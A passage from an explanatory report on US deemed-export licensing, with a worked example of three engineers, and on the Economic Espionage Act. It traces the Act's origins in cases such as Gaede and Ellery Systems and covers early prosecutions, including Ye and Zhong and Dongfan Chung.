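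The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of these controls, applies the deemed-export rule to source code but not to object code. Source code is the text that programmers write, and object code is the version that a computer runs. A foreign engineer can therefore use a controlled program at work without a deemed export, but her employer may need a licence before letting her read its source code.

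### Three engineers on one project

Suppose a chip company in Oregon hired three engineers in January 2025 to develop a process for making gate-all-around transistors, a recent design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel that carries it. All three were born in China. Lin is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, Zhou is a Chinese citizen with permanent residence, and Tang became a US citizen in 2015.

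The company must first determine whether the technology is controlled. The rule does not cover published information, the results of fundamental research, the contents of certain patent applications or ordinary university teaching. The inspector general's staff gave the example of a course on designing high-performance machine tools. A university can teach it to foreign graduate students without a licence, but a company that teaches them the same material as a proprietary course needs one. The Oregon process is a company secret, and Commerce added gate-all-around technology to its control list in September 2024. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement by sending a letter to one company, as it did for two of Anthropic's AI models in June 2026, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

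Next, the company checks whether each engineer is a foreign person. Tang is a citizen and Zhou is a permanent resident. *Deemed exports*, a Bureau of Industry and Security guidance page for employers, confirms that the rule applies to neither, so the company can show both of them the whole process. Lin is a foreign person, so the company has to go on to the next step for her.

The company then needs to know which country she counts as belonging to. Under the federal regulation *15 CFR 734.13*, this is her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which for Lin is China. If she had become a Canadian citizen before taking the job, she would count as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, the company can ask the bureau, which looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties.

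Commerce requires a licence to send this technology to China, so the company looks for an exception. Some exceptions allow the release of certain technology to citizens of partner countries, but Just Security found no comparable exception for citizens of China. Commerce also exempted some employees who were already in their jobs on 6 September 2024. Lin started four months later, so her employer needs a licence for her.

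The application includes Lin's CV, visa type and list of publications. Commerce consults the Defense, State and Energy departments, and in the early 2000s it also sent every applicant's name to the FBI. The CIA stopped reviewing these applications individually in October 2001 because its checks had turned up so little. While the application is pending, the company has to keep Lin away from the controlled work.

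The three engineers may have identical skills and equally strong ties to China. Zhou could take his knowledge of the process there as easily as Lin could, and the inspector general objected to this. Permanent residents face no travel restrictions. The rule apparently left them out because they had made a commitment to the United States and would probably stay. That is a reasonable guess about most of them, but nobody checks whether it is true of any particular one.

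### The dispute over country of birth

In 2004 the inspector general mainly criticized the policy of counting only an employee's most recent citizenship or residency. Someone born in Iran who had become a Canadian citizen counted as Canadian, even if she was still an Iranian citizen, so her American employer rarely needed a licence. If she had come directly from Iran, the employer would have had to apply for one. The inspector general recommended requiring a licence whenever an employee was born in a country for which the technology was controlled. In 1998 the State Department had urged Commerce to consider place of birth, and Commerce could not say whether it had ever replied.

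A second recommendation was to change "and" to "or" in Commerce's definition of "use". Commerce controls technology for the use of certain equipment, and it defines use as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Some licensing officials took the "and" to mean that a licence was necessary only if a foreign person learned enough to do all six. The inspector general wanted the change because hardly anyone does all six jobs on one machine. The controls covered fermenters of 20 litres or more, because large fermenters can help to make biological weapons, and two of the nine universities that the staff visited had fermenters of 250 and 300 litres. Under the proposed wording, teaching a foreign student to run one might have required a licence.

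The staff also found that Commerce had approved 78 of 107 applications for citizens of Iran and Iraq between fiscal year 2000 and June 2003, despite a general policy of refusing exports to both countries. Commerce relied on a 1997 opinion in which one of its lawyers concluded that the laws against exports to Iran did not cover an Iranian in the United States unless the company knew that he meant to send the technology to Iran. So Commerce still considered intent when it granted licences, although it had removed intent from the definition of an export in 1994.

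Commerce asked for public comments on the recommendations in March 2005 and received 311, many from universities. Almost all the comments on country of birth opposed using it. Companies feared that they would break privacy and anti-discrimination laws in the United States and abroad, and universities feared that foreign researchers would feel unwelcome. Tens of thousands of people born in China had become Canadian citizens, according to Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions withdrawn*, and the change would have made it much harder for the scientists among them to work in American laboratories.

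Commerce withdrew the proposals in May 2006. Commerce reasoned in its Federal Register notice (2006) that people choose to become citizens or permanent residents of a country and so declare an affiliation with it, while birth is a matter of "mere geographical circumstances". It also kept the "and" in the definition of "use". The control on use dated from the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet bloc would copy Western machines, and Commerce argued that only someone who knew all six activities would know enough to copy one.

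Many commenters pointed out that the inspector general had presented no evidence that the changes would make the country safer, and no case of a laboratory illegally transferring "use" technology. The objection was fair, but the lack of cases did not prove much, because Commerce did not inspect the companies and laboratories that held licences and so was unlikely to discover many leaks. The test by country of birth would have imposed a certain burden on a large group of people for a benefit that nobody had estimated.

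Commerce had meanwhile appointed an outside panel, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, to review the whole system. Norman Augustine, the retired head of the defence company Lockheed Martin, chaired it, and its members came from industry, universities and government. The committee concluded unanimously in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) that the system "no longer effectively serves its intended purpose". It noted that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export-control groups to license deemed exports. Other countries relied mainly on visa checks, intelligence and intellectual-property law.

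The committee thought that the United States would usually gain more by joining in research abroad than by guarding what it already knew. Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* reported in 2008 that the committee wanted to put "higher fences" around a few technologies. Its report opened with a warning from McGeorge Bundy, the former national security adviser, that people who guard their toothbrushes as zealously as their diamonds will probably lose more diamonds.

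Twelve business organisations questioned whether the committee's recommendations for a lighter system were practical, according to the National Foreign Trade Council's website, NFTC (2008). Commerce reviewed the recommendations and began consulting other agencies, but the licensing system remained in place. A 2016 rewrite of the regulations added to the rule the policy of using a foreign employee's most recent citizenship or residency.

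### How many people the licences cover

Few companies apply for deemed-export licences, and Commerce refuses very few applications. In fiscal year 2003 it handled 846, approving 777, rejecting nine and returning 60 without action. Four companies submitted more than 60 per cent of that year's applications. The inspector general's figures for fiscal years 2000 to 2003 add up to 19 rejections among 3,545 applications. Companies may have avoided applying for people they expected Commerce to refuse, so the refusals may understate how many people the rule kept away from controlled work.

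The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared licences with visas in *Export Controls* (2011) for 13 countries that the government considered a concern. From fiscal year 2004 to 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million visas for people from those countries to work in engineering, computing and the sciences. Commerce Department licences covered 3,178 people from the same countries, or about one person for every 330 visas.

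That ratio does not show that hundreds of thousands of people worked without a necessary licence. Most jobs in computing involve no controlled technology, and GAO acknowledged that a visa holder does not automatically need a licence. The totals also combine countries with very different rates. One country, which GAO did not name in the public version, accounted for about 818,000 of the visas but only 444 of the people with licences. Another accounted for about 149,000 visas and 2,184 people with licences, a rate 27 times as high. One would expect such a difference if the controls were much stricter for the second country.

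Commerce argued that the numbers were about right because roughly 0.3 per cent of ordinary exports also needed a licence. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two proportions should match. Neither agency knew how many of the visa holders should have had licences. GAO recommended finding out, and Commerce agreed.

Commerce had been looking less actively for violations. It screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad for possible deemed exports in fiscal year 2001. In fiscal year 2009 it screened 150, having decided to rely on leads and intelligence instead. Between 2004 and 2009 it fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releasing controlled technology to foreign nationals without permission. The largest fine in a deemed-export case was $560,000.

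The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, applied for 37 licences on Commerce's advice about the meaning of "use". Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply.

Since 2011 the government has also asked about deemed exports when an employer sponsors a foreign worker. *Deemed Export*, a staff guide from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organisation, explains that Form I-129, the petition for a temporary work visa, contains a "Deemed Export Attestation" for certain types of visa. The employer must certify whether it will need a licence to release controlled technology to the worker. An employer that signs the form can hardly claim later that it didn't know about the rule. But it may still classify its technology wrongly, and the form alone doesn't show whether its answer is true.

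### What a technology control plan contains

A licence usually comes with conditions. Commerce might forbid a company to involve the employee in defence contracts, for example, or require it to monitor her use of powerful computers. Companies put such limits into practice through a technology control plan, and many write one even for employees who need no licence, to keep them away from anything that would require one. The bureau looks for six elements, which Just Security lists. At Lin's company, they might work like this:

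- Management commitment: a senior manager signs the plan, pays for it and makes someone responsible for running it.
- Physical security: the company develops the controlled process in a locked area, uses badges to limit who can enter and has someone escort visitors.
- Information security: the process files sit in a separate folder that only approved accounts can open, and the system records who opens them.
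- Personnel screening: the company checks each person's citizenship and residency status, and compares names with government lists of restricted people and organisations.
- Training: everyone on the project learns what is controlled, including Lin's colleagues, who are the people most likely to release something to her by accident.
- Self-evaluation: the company tests the plan regularly, for example by comparing the list of approved accounts with the accounts that actually opened the folder, and corrects what has gone wrong.

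In an ordinary office, the information-security and training measures matter most, because a locked door does little good if a colleague forwards the process file to the whole team or explains it in a meeting Lin is regularly invited to.

Commerce has rarely checked whether companies follow these plans. In 2004 the inspector general reported that the bureau made no visits to see whether licence holders were meeting their conditions, even though the Defense Department had approved some licences on the understanding that the bureau would monitor compliance. The bureau started a monitoring programme in fiscal year 2006 and ended it after fiscal year 2007, citing its budget and other priorities.

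### Stricter rules for arms

Technology designed for weapons comes under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, releasing arms-related technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

This is close to what the inspector general wanted Commerce to do. Commerce's rule treats an engineer who was born a Chinese citizen and later became a Canadian as only Canadian, while ITAR treats her as both. The difference can decide whether she gets the job, because the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. If Lin's company designed its chips for missile guidance, it could expect a refusal and would have to keep her off the project. Zhou could be completely excluded until the day he received his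 green card and then have full access, because a permanent resident is not a foreign person under ITAR either.

One part of ITAR, section 126.18, relies less on nationality. It lets foreign organisations that already have permission to receive American defence technology share technical data with employees of other nationalities. Either the host government must have cleared the employees, or the organisation must have screened them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, continuing dealings with a country's agents and business ties. The exemption would not help Lin's employer because it covers only foreign organisations, but it shows how a government can judge an employee by his conduct as well as by the passports he has held.

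### Foreign employees under the chip controls of 2022–2024

In October 2022 Commerce began requiring companies to get a licence before exporting advanced AI chips, or the technology for designing and making them, to China, and it would refuse most applications. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) exempted deemed exports from this requirement. A company therefore needed a licence to email an AI chip design to an engineer in Shanghai but could show it to a Chinese citizen in its California office without one, unless another entry on the control list covered the design.

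Commerce gave no reason alongside that sentence. Workload may have been one reason, since the bureau expected the new AI chip controls to add about 1,600 licence applications a year even without deemed exports.

The same rule placed lighter controls on less powerful chips, mainly affecting Iran, Syria and North Korea. Foreign employees who already had lawful access to the technology for these chips could keep receiving it, and their employers needed a licence only for technology beyond what the employees had already been allowed to see. Commerce asked for comments on deemed exports when it widened the chip controls in October 2023, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

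The September 2024 rule on gate-all-around transistors, quantum computers and other technologies was more generous to existing staff. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the new requirements generally did not apply to foreign employees and contractors already in their jobs on 6 September. The exemption also covered future versions of the technology, so engineers would not lose access as their projects advanced.

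Commerce made an exception for gate-all-around technology and people from two groups of countries, both of which include China. Those already employed could keep working under a general licence, a standing permission that spares the employer from applying for each person, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies*. In return, employers had to report to Commerce every year. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls, Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) quotes the bureau as saying the reports would give it "necessary visibility and oversight".

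The exemptions were meant to avoid disrupting research already under way, as JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* explains. Without them, companies would have had to remove people from projects they had helped to build. The compromise depends on the hiring date, which doesn't indicate how likely someone is to take secrets. A Chinese engineer who joined the Oregon company in August 2024 can work on the process under the general licence, but Lin, who may have the same background and do the same job, has to wait for her own licence.

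### Relying on the employer

The main criticism of the deemed-export rule is that it depends on the employer's honesty and competence. The company classifies its own technology, decides whether to apply for a licence and enforces the licence conditions, usually without a visit from Commerce. Companies can also break the rule by accident. The inspector general described a small defence contractor that made pressure and magnetic-field sensors for a missile system and let a South African employee work on two contracts involving controlled technology. The contractor understood the rules for classified information but had relied on its contracts to learn what else was controlled.

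The rule also does not cover insiders who are citizens, such as Bell, Chung and Zheng. A licence does not stop a foreign person from stealing, either. It lets the company show her the technology, and after that she can copy files as easily as anyone else with access.

Defenders of the rule can answer that it makes companies find out who has access to which technology. To complete Lin's visa petition honestly, her employer has to know which of its processes are controlled, where it keeps the files and who can open them. A company needs the same information to limit any insider's access or to investigate a theft, and many would not collect it without a legal reason. Commerce officials also told GAO that employers have a financial incentive to protect their secrets. But the department's enforcement staff said that many small and medium-sized employers had no means of protecting sensitive technology.

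The defence is plausible, but nobody has measured whether companies subject to the rule lose fewer secrets. If Lin's employer uses the information to limit the process files to people who need them and to watch for unusual copying by anyone, the rule may also help prevent thefts by citizens. If the company only blocks Lin's account, it has met its legal duty, but Zhou and Tang can still copy all the process files.

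## The cases behind the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and what it requires

A deemed-export licence determines whether a company may show its technology to a foreign employee, but it carries no penalty for copying that technology. Before October 1996, no general federal law made such copying a crime. Prosecutors had to use laws written for other crimes, as they had against Hitachi in 1982, and the courts were making the most useful of those laws harder to apply.

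### Why the older laws did not fit

Congress passed the National Stolen Property Act in the 1930s to catch criminals who drove stolen property across state lines, beyond the reach of local police. The act covers "goods, wares, merchandise", securities and money. In 1985 the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction under the act for distributing bootleg Elvis Presley records, and suggested that the act applied only to physical goods. In 1991 the federal appeals court for Colorado and several neighbouring states held in *United States v. Brown* that the act did not cover purely intellectual property. So a thief who sent the text of a manual over a telephone line might escape prison under the act, even though he could be imprisoned for carrying a printed copy into another state.

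Prosecutors could also try the mail and wire fraud laws. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1987 that confidential business information was property under those laws, but many thieves used neither the mail nor wire communications. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Industrial Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) added that someone who copies a file leaves the owner with the original and so may not have defrauded the owner of it.

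Prosecutions before the Act had uneven results. FBI director Louis Freeh gave examples at a February 1996 hearing, recorded in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Economic Espionage* (1996). In one case, the defendants offered an undercover agent two secret fermentation processes for making drugs, which belonged to Merck and Schering-Plough and had cost more than $750 million to develop. A court convicted each defendant on 12 counts of conspiracy, fraud and moving stolen property. In another case, two people sold an undercover agent Hughes's bid and pricing data for a $3 billion cruise missile contract. One got four months in prison and the other a year's probation.

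Sometimes prosecutors would not proceed. The FBI wanted to monitor one of a group of consultants who were trying to sell American technology to foreign powers, but a federal prosecutor refused, citing *Brown*. In another investigation, a broker had paid a company's employees for its bid on a construction project abroad. American prosecutors declined the case, but two other brokers went to prison after a British investigation of the same project.

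The older laws sometimes worked, but whether they did depended on details that had little to do with the harm, such as how the thief had moved the information. State law filled few of the gaps. Senator Herb Kohl, who sponsored the new legislation with Senator Arlen Specter, counted 20 states that allowed prosecution for this kind of theft. Companies could sue, but a young engineer could rarely pay the damages, and a foreign government was hard to bring to court.

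### Guillermo Gaede

Guillermo "Bill" Gaede, an Argentine engineer, worked for the chip maker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) from 1983 to 1993 and then for its rival Intel until 1994. He got both jobs without a valid visa. In 1995 he told the New York Times that he had stolen designs and manufacturing instructions for the 386, 486 and Pentium processors and given them to Cuba, China and Iran. He said he stole at first out of love for communism and later for money, according to Deseret News' *Argentine Says He Stole Computer Secrets*.

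By the time Intel hired him, Gaede had approached the CIA and was working with the FBI against Cuban intelligence. The FBI said it had warned Intel about him, which Intel denied. Intel dismissed him in June 1994 after learning what he had done at AMD. By then he had filmed the Pentium manufacturing specifications at home by pointing a camera at the screen of a terminal Intel had given him, a method that leaves no copied file for a company to find.

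Prosecutors charged Gaede over a videotape about the Pentium that someone had sent to AMD, which handed it straight to Intel. The charges were mail fraud and interstate transportation of stolen property, with a maximum of 14 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Intel Employee Pleads Innocent* (1995). Gaede said the government had framed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Fraud Suspect Says He's Victim of Setup*. He pleaded guilty in March 1996 and received a 33-month prison sentence.

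The evidence that he passed technology to foreign governments is weaker than the evidence of the theft. AMD confirmed that he had taken "a significant amount" of its intellectual property and given it to Cuba. The New York Times corroborated many of the details he gave but could not confirm his account of his dealings with foreign governments, and the charges concerned a tape that went to an American competitor. The Senate Judiciary Committee still wrote that China, Cuba and Iran had used his material to close the gap with American technology. None of the three had a sophisticated chip industry, and the newspaper did not expect American companies to be harmed soon. This fits the Bucy report's argument.

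Gaede's case was also an odd example of a gap in the law, because he was convicted under the old laws, which readily covered sending a tape through the mail. In 2001 a judge in the same federal district sentenced Say Lye Ow to 24 months under the new act for copying a trade secret (U.S. Department of Justice, 2001). That was a shorter sentence than Gaede had received under the old laws.

### Ellery Systems

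The Ellery case fits the argument for a new law much better. Ellery Systems, a company in Boulder, Colorado, with about 25 employees, wrote software that let programs work together across networks and supplied it to NASA astrophysics projects. In early 1994 one of its employees, a Chinese citizen who had lived in the United States for five years, returned from a trip to China and resigned within days. The day after he resigned, the source code for Ellery's products was sent over the internet to a friend of his at a software company in Denver. The code had cost $950,000 to produce, according to *Espionage Killed the Company*, an account on a US government website.

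Ellery's former chief executive, Geoffrey Shaw, told the 1996 Senate hearing that the defendants had admitted taking the code, deleting the copyright notices and lying to the company about it. They had also admitted meeting Chinese officials and agreeing to provide the technology to a Chinese company for $550,000. Grand juries indicted them, but prosecutors dropped the case before trial.

The US attorney had warned Shaw within days that wire fraud might be the only available charge and would be very hard to prove. *Brown* was binding in Colorado, so the stolen-property law could not apply unless someone had carried away a physical object, and nobody had. The wire fraud law covers only communications that cross a state or national border. This one had gone from Boulder to Denver, about 30 miles away, so prosecutors would have had to show that the data left Colorado on the way.

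The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the Chinese government was behind the theft. An FBI agent told the judge that the theft fitted the profile of Chinese intelligence operations, and the money allegedly came from a state-controlled trading corporation. But the employee was to use the money to start his own software company in the United States, which suggests ordinary ambition at least as strongly as government involvement. He had joined a protest in Denver against the Tiananmen Square crackdown, and friends said he hoped to become a US citizen. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that he apparently wanted the code for his personal use, "possibly at the behest of a foreign government". Shaw said that nobody would ever know whether it had been espionage and that the defendants were legally innocent.

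Shaw also blamed the theft for Ellery's closure. He was well placed to know, but no court tested that claim either. Ellery still had its own copy of the code, and many of its staff moved to Shaw's next company.

### The French allegations

According to press reports from around 1990, French intelligence recruited agents in the European offices of IBM, Texas Instruments and Corning, and passed what they supplied to Bull, a state-owned French computer maker. These are among the best-known claims of spying by an ally, but there is little public evidence for them.

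The closest official account is a statement by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, for the 1996 hearing. It said the intelligence agency of "Country B" had recruited agents in the late 1980s at the European offices of three American computer and electronics firms. The agents were apparently stealing "unusually sensitive technical information" for a struggling company at home. This closely matches the French story, but GAO named neither the country nor the firms, and it was repeating the conclusions of intelligence agencies whose evidence remained secret. Freeh quoted the former head of another unnamed service as saying that his state had used its spies for decades "to procure information for its own firms".

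It is therefore reasonable to think that something like the alleged operation took place. How much the agents took from each of the three companies, and whether it helped Bull, is unknown, and no American court has tested the claims. The 1996 act might not have brought the case to court, because it applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone commits an act in the United States that furthers the crime. A French employee who handed a file to a French officer in Paris would probably fall outside it.

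### What Congress relied on

The Senate Judiciary Committee discussed Gaede and Ellery alongside thefts with no known link to a foreign state. An engineer at an air bag manufacturer in Arizona had sent potential buyers a price list for his employer's secrets, including $500 for its capital budget plan. Fonar, which made medical scanners, complained that a service company had hired its former engineers to get its diagnostic software and schematics, then ignored a court order to stop. The committee also described the drug fermentation case.

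The House Judiciary Committee's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996) relied on Freeh's testimony that the FBI was investigating activities linked to 23 countries, and on a survey by a society of corporate security professionals. It named no individual theft. According to the committee, the survey identified foreign nationals in 21 per cent of incidents where the nationality of those responsible was known. Freeh described what seems to be the same figure as "foreign involvement", which is different because a foreign national may steal for an American company and a citizen may steal for a foreign one. Freeh also reported that people in a position of trust, mostly current and former employees, had committed 74 per cent of the incidents.

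The highest estimate of the total loss, attributed to a White House office, was nearly $100 billion a year. Freeh acknowledged that neither the FBI nor the intelligence agencies had systematically evaluated the cost. The case for a criminal law did not depend on the total, but the estimates made Congress feel an urgency that the evidence could not justify.

Kohl argued that it makes no difference to a ruined business whether the thief was French, Chinese or American. Congress agreed and made it a crime to steal trade secrets for anyone's benefit, with a heavier penalty when the beneficiary is a foreign state.

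### The two crimes

President Clinton signed the Economic Espionage Act on 11 October 1996. The two crimes cover the same conduct but differ in what the defendant must intend or know:

| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Trade-secret theft (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly stealing, copying, sending, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authorisation, or attempting or conspiring to do so | The same |
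| Who benefits | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in any way | Anyone other than the owner, economically |
| Harm to the owner | No requirement | The defendant intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner |
| Link to commerce | No requirement | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
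| Largest fine for a person | $5 million (originally $500,000) | Generally $250,000, or twice the gain or loss |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater (originally $10 million) | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater (originally $5 million) |

A 2012 law that took effect in January 2013 raised the fines for economic espionage but did not change the prison terms. In 2016, Congress raised the fine for organisations that commit ordinary trade-secret theft.

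In an economic espionage case, unlike a trade-secret theft case, prosecutors must prove the foreign benefit but need not prove that anyone expected to make money or that the secret's owner would be harmed.

The act's mental element is also stricter than the House committee had proposed. The committee's bill would have covered anyone with "reason to believe" that a foreign government would benefit, but the final act requires intent or knowledge, so carelessness about where a secret might end up is not enough. The bill also set maximum prison terms of 25 and 15 years.

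The original commerce requirement covered only secrets related to a product "produced for" or "placed in" commerce. In 2012, a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had taken trading software from Goldman Sachs, because the bank used the software itself and had no plans to sell it. The court also held that the code was not "goods" under the older stolen-property law. Later that year, Congress changed the wording to include services and products that a company only uses internally.

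Many companies had kept quiet about thefts partly because they feared a trial would make the secret public. To address this, the act also lets judges issue orders to keep the information confidential, and the government can appeal immediately if a judge orders its disclosure.

Some of the conduct that companies described to Congress, such as hiring another company's employees, remained legal after the Act. Hughes complained that a new company with Southeast Asian funding had hired its engineering director and seven other key employees to work on electric cars. Hughes later found a package of detailed schematics in its mail room, ready to be sent to the new company. Sending such documents without permission is the kind of act the law now punishes.

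### What counts as a foreign instrumentality

Under the definition given earlier, an organisation that a foreign government "substantially" owns, controls or sponsors is a foreign instrumentality. A ministry's laboratory clearly qualifies. But the statute does not define "substantially", and "sponsored" could describe a great many companies and universities.

The bill's managers tried to narrow the term in an explanation printed in the Congressional Record's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996). They rejected a mathematical test and asked instead whether the foreign government directed the company's activities in practice. Majority state ownership would not be enough by itself, and a stake of only 10 per cent would not exempt a company from scrutiny.

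That explanation is sensible but hard to apply. Officials may appoint the chairman of a state-owned steel company that otherwise chooses its own suppliers and competes for customers like any private firm. Governments own or fund public universities in most countries but seldom tell a chemistry professor what to study. A start-up with a municipal grant and free office space is government-sponsored in the everyday sense, though the city may have no say in what it makes. Ellery itself developed much of its early technology with Defense Department money, but few Americans would have called it an arm of the US government.

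This breadth helps prosecutors when a government uses a company to conceal its role. It also means that in countries where the state invests widely, an engineer who steals for private gain may face an espionage charge if he knows that the state funds his new employer.

### The same file under four sets of facts

Suppose an engineer in Ohio copies a file that describes her employer's secret coating for battery parts. The company protects the file and sells its batteries nationally, and she knows that she has no permission to take it. What she has committed depends on what she means to do with it:

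- She gives it to a private competitor in Texas in return for a job. This is trade-secret theft, because she intends the competitor to profit and knows that her employer will lose by it.
- She sells it to a battery maker that she knows a foreign government owns and directs. Prosecutors can charge both crimes.
- She sends it free of charge to a foreign defence ministry's laboratory because she wants to help that country's army. This is economic espionage. Trade-secret theft would be harder to prove, since she was not trying to give anyone an economic benefit.
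- She keeps it for a private company that she plans to start abroad, and six months later she asks a foreign city for a grant. The copying is trade-secret theft. It is economic espionage only if she already intended or knew that a foreign government or instrumentality would benefit, and the later application is weak evidence of that.

### Civil suits under the Defend Trade Secrets Act

The 1996 act let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a violation, but it gave companies no right to sue. Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a secret can sue in federal court for damages and for an order against using the secret. A judge can award up to three times the damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can have the stolen material seized before the defendant knows about the case. Courts may not bar people from a new job merely because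 of what they know, and the law protects employees who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. A civil claim needs less proof than a prosecution and does not require a foreign link. It is most useful against a defendant with money or a business in the United States, so a company that wins a case over secrets taken to a state-owned firm abroad may be unable to collect any damages.

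## The first economic espionage trials, 2001–2014

Prosecutors made little use of the new act's economic espionage section at first. The first indictment came in May 2001, in Ohio, and the first convictions came in December 2006, ten years after the act became law. AP's *Engineers sentenced to 1 year for espionage case* attributed the small number of cases mainly to the difficulty of proving that a defendant meant to benefit a foreign country. Prosecutors told AP that investigations often stalled because other countries did not cooperate. Courts had to infer a defendant's intent, usually from papers that agents found in a house or a suitcase.

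### Fei Ye and Ming Zhong

Fei Ye, a US citizen, and Ming Zhong, a permanent resident, were both originally from China, according to the Department of Justice's *Pair from Cupertino and San Jose, California, Indicted for Economic Espionage* (2002). Both had worked for the Silicon Valley chip companies Transmeta and Trident Microsystems, and Ye had also worked for Sun Microsystems and NEC Electronics. On 23 November 2001 federal agents arrested them at San Francisco airport as they tried to board a flight to China. Their luggage held Transmeta circuit diagrams, four CDs of design files and a Sun document on methods of chip design. Agents found more papers from their employers at the men's homes and in Zhong's office at Transmeta.

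The two engineers, Fei Ye and Ming Zhong, planned to sell a microprocessor in China through their own company, Supervision. They had told recruits that the city of Hangzhou was funding the company and that they were applying to the 863 Program, a Chinese government fund for high-technology research, with the help of a professor at Zhejiang University. In the indictment, *United States v. Fei Ye and Ming Zhong*, Justice Department prosecutors named the city, the program and the university as instrumentalities of the Chinese government, but did not accuse anyone in that government of taking part.

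The evidence of intent came from the company's paperwork. In its charter, the company promised to raise China's ability to design advanced chips and compete with the world's leaders. A panel of Chinese experts had judged the project important for the country's chip industry and recommended that government departments support it. None of these papers showed that any official knew the designs were stolen.

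Prosecutors charged economic espionage only for the material in the men's luggage, and ordinary trade-secret theft for what the men had left at home and in the office. The prosecutors gave no reason, but carrying a circuit diagram to China is better evidence of a plan to use it there than keeping it at home or in the office.

Each man pleaded guilty to two counts of economic espionage. According to the Department of Justice's *Two Men Plead Guilty to Stealing Trade Secrets from Silicon Valley Companies* (2006), they admitted that Hangzhou and the province of Zhejiang were to fund Supervision and share any profits from its chips. This commercial arrangement was the clearest foreign benefit in the case. The men were sentenced seven years after the arrest. Each faced up to 30 years in prison but received one year because he had cooperated with investigators.

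Because of the guilty pleas, no jury tested the government's theory. Prosecutors soon used a similar theory in the same San Jose court against Lan Lee, a US citizen, and Yuefei Ge, a Chinese national. They accused the pair of taking designs from their employer, the chip company NetLogic Microsystems, and seeking money from the 863 Program for a start-up. Robertson (2009) reported in *Rare economic espionage case ends in jury deadlock* that Lee and Ge were the first people to face a jury for economic espionage. The jury acquitted them on two counts and deadlocked on three.

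In 2010 Judge James Ware acquitted Lee and Ge of the remaining espionage charges, leaving one charge of trade-secret theft. He held that prosecutors had to show that the men meant to confer a benefit on China, "not receive a benefit from it". A grant application mostly shows what the applicant hopes to get, but Ye and Zhong had also admitted what they would give in return.

### Dongfan Chung

Chung was born in China in 1936 and became a US citizen in 1972. He spent most of his career calculating the stresses on the front fuselage of the space shuttle, at Rockwell and at Boeing, which bought Rockwell's space division in 1996. He retired in 2002 but returned as a contractor the next year to help study the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*.

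The FBI came across Chung through another suspect, Chi Mak, a naval contractor's engineer who was later convicted of acting as an unregistered foreign agent. According to Judge Susan Graber's 2011 opinion in *United States v. Chung*, agents searching Mak's home found Chung's name in Mak's address books and a 1987 letter to Chung from Gu Weihao, a senior Chinese aviation official. Gu thanked Chung for earlier help and asked for information about airliners and the space shuttle. The agents also found an unaddressed list of requests for aviation technology, to which Mak had no access.

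Agents then searched Chung's rubbish and found more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. In September 2006 Chung agreed to a search of his home, where agents found about 300,000 pages of company documents, most of them in binders in an unfinished storage area under the house.

Prosecutors based the espionage charges on only six of those documents. Two concerned the Delta IV rocket, and four concerned an antenna that NASA considered for the shuttle but never installed. Chung argued that the antenna papers were not trade secrets, partly because Boeing had no competitor for the job of installing it. A Boeing engineer testified that the papers' lists of tasks and hours would show a rival how the company worked and what each kind of job cost it. The appeals court inferred that a rival could use the lists to underbid Boeing on later projects.

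#### Inferring intent from old letters

Because of the five-year statute of limitations, prosecutors had to prove that Chung committed crimes after 6 February 2003, but their best evidence of his dealings with China came from the 1980s.

In 1985 an official of a Chinese aviation trading company asked Chung about the fatigue life of aircraft and helicopters, meaning how long their structures last under repeated stress. He also offered information about the space shuttle, which he acknowledged was "classified as secret". That July, at an aircraft factory in Nanchang, Chung received a written list of technical questions, which prosecutors called a tasking list. He later sent the factory's chief engineer answers to questions left over from the visit. An FBI agent testified that documents matching the factory's list were still in Chung's house two decades later.

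Gu's 1987 letter was the most incriminating. In it, he offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou, where he and Chung could talk "in a small setting, which is very safe". He suggested that Chung say he was visiting relatives, or that an art institution invite Chung's wife so that Chung could accompany her. He also recommended passing information through Mak, which he said was safer than other channels.

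Gu's last known request for information was in 1988. But Chung gave talks on the shuttle in China in 2001, and before another trip in 2002 he downloaded more than 500 shuttle specifications from a restricted Boeing database. He used correction fluid to cover user names, dates or other details on more than a third of them. One had Mak's name and telephone numbers written on it. During 2003 he indexed the specifications on his home computer over many sessions and downloaded more. He flew to China again that December, but nobody established what he did there.

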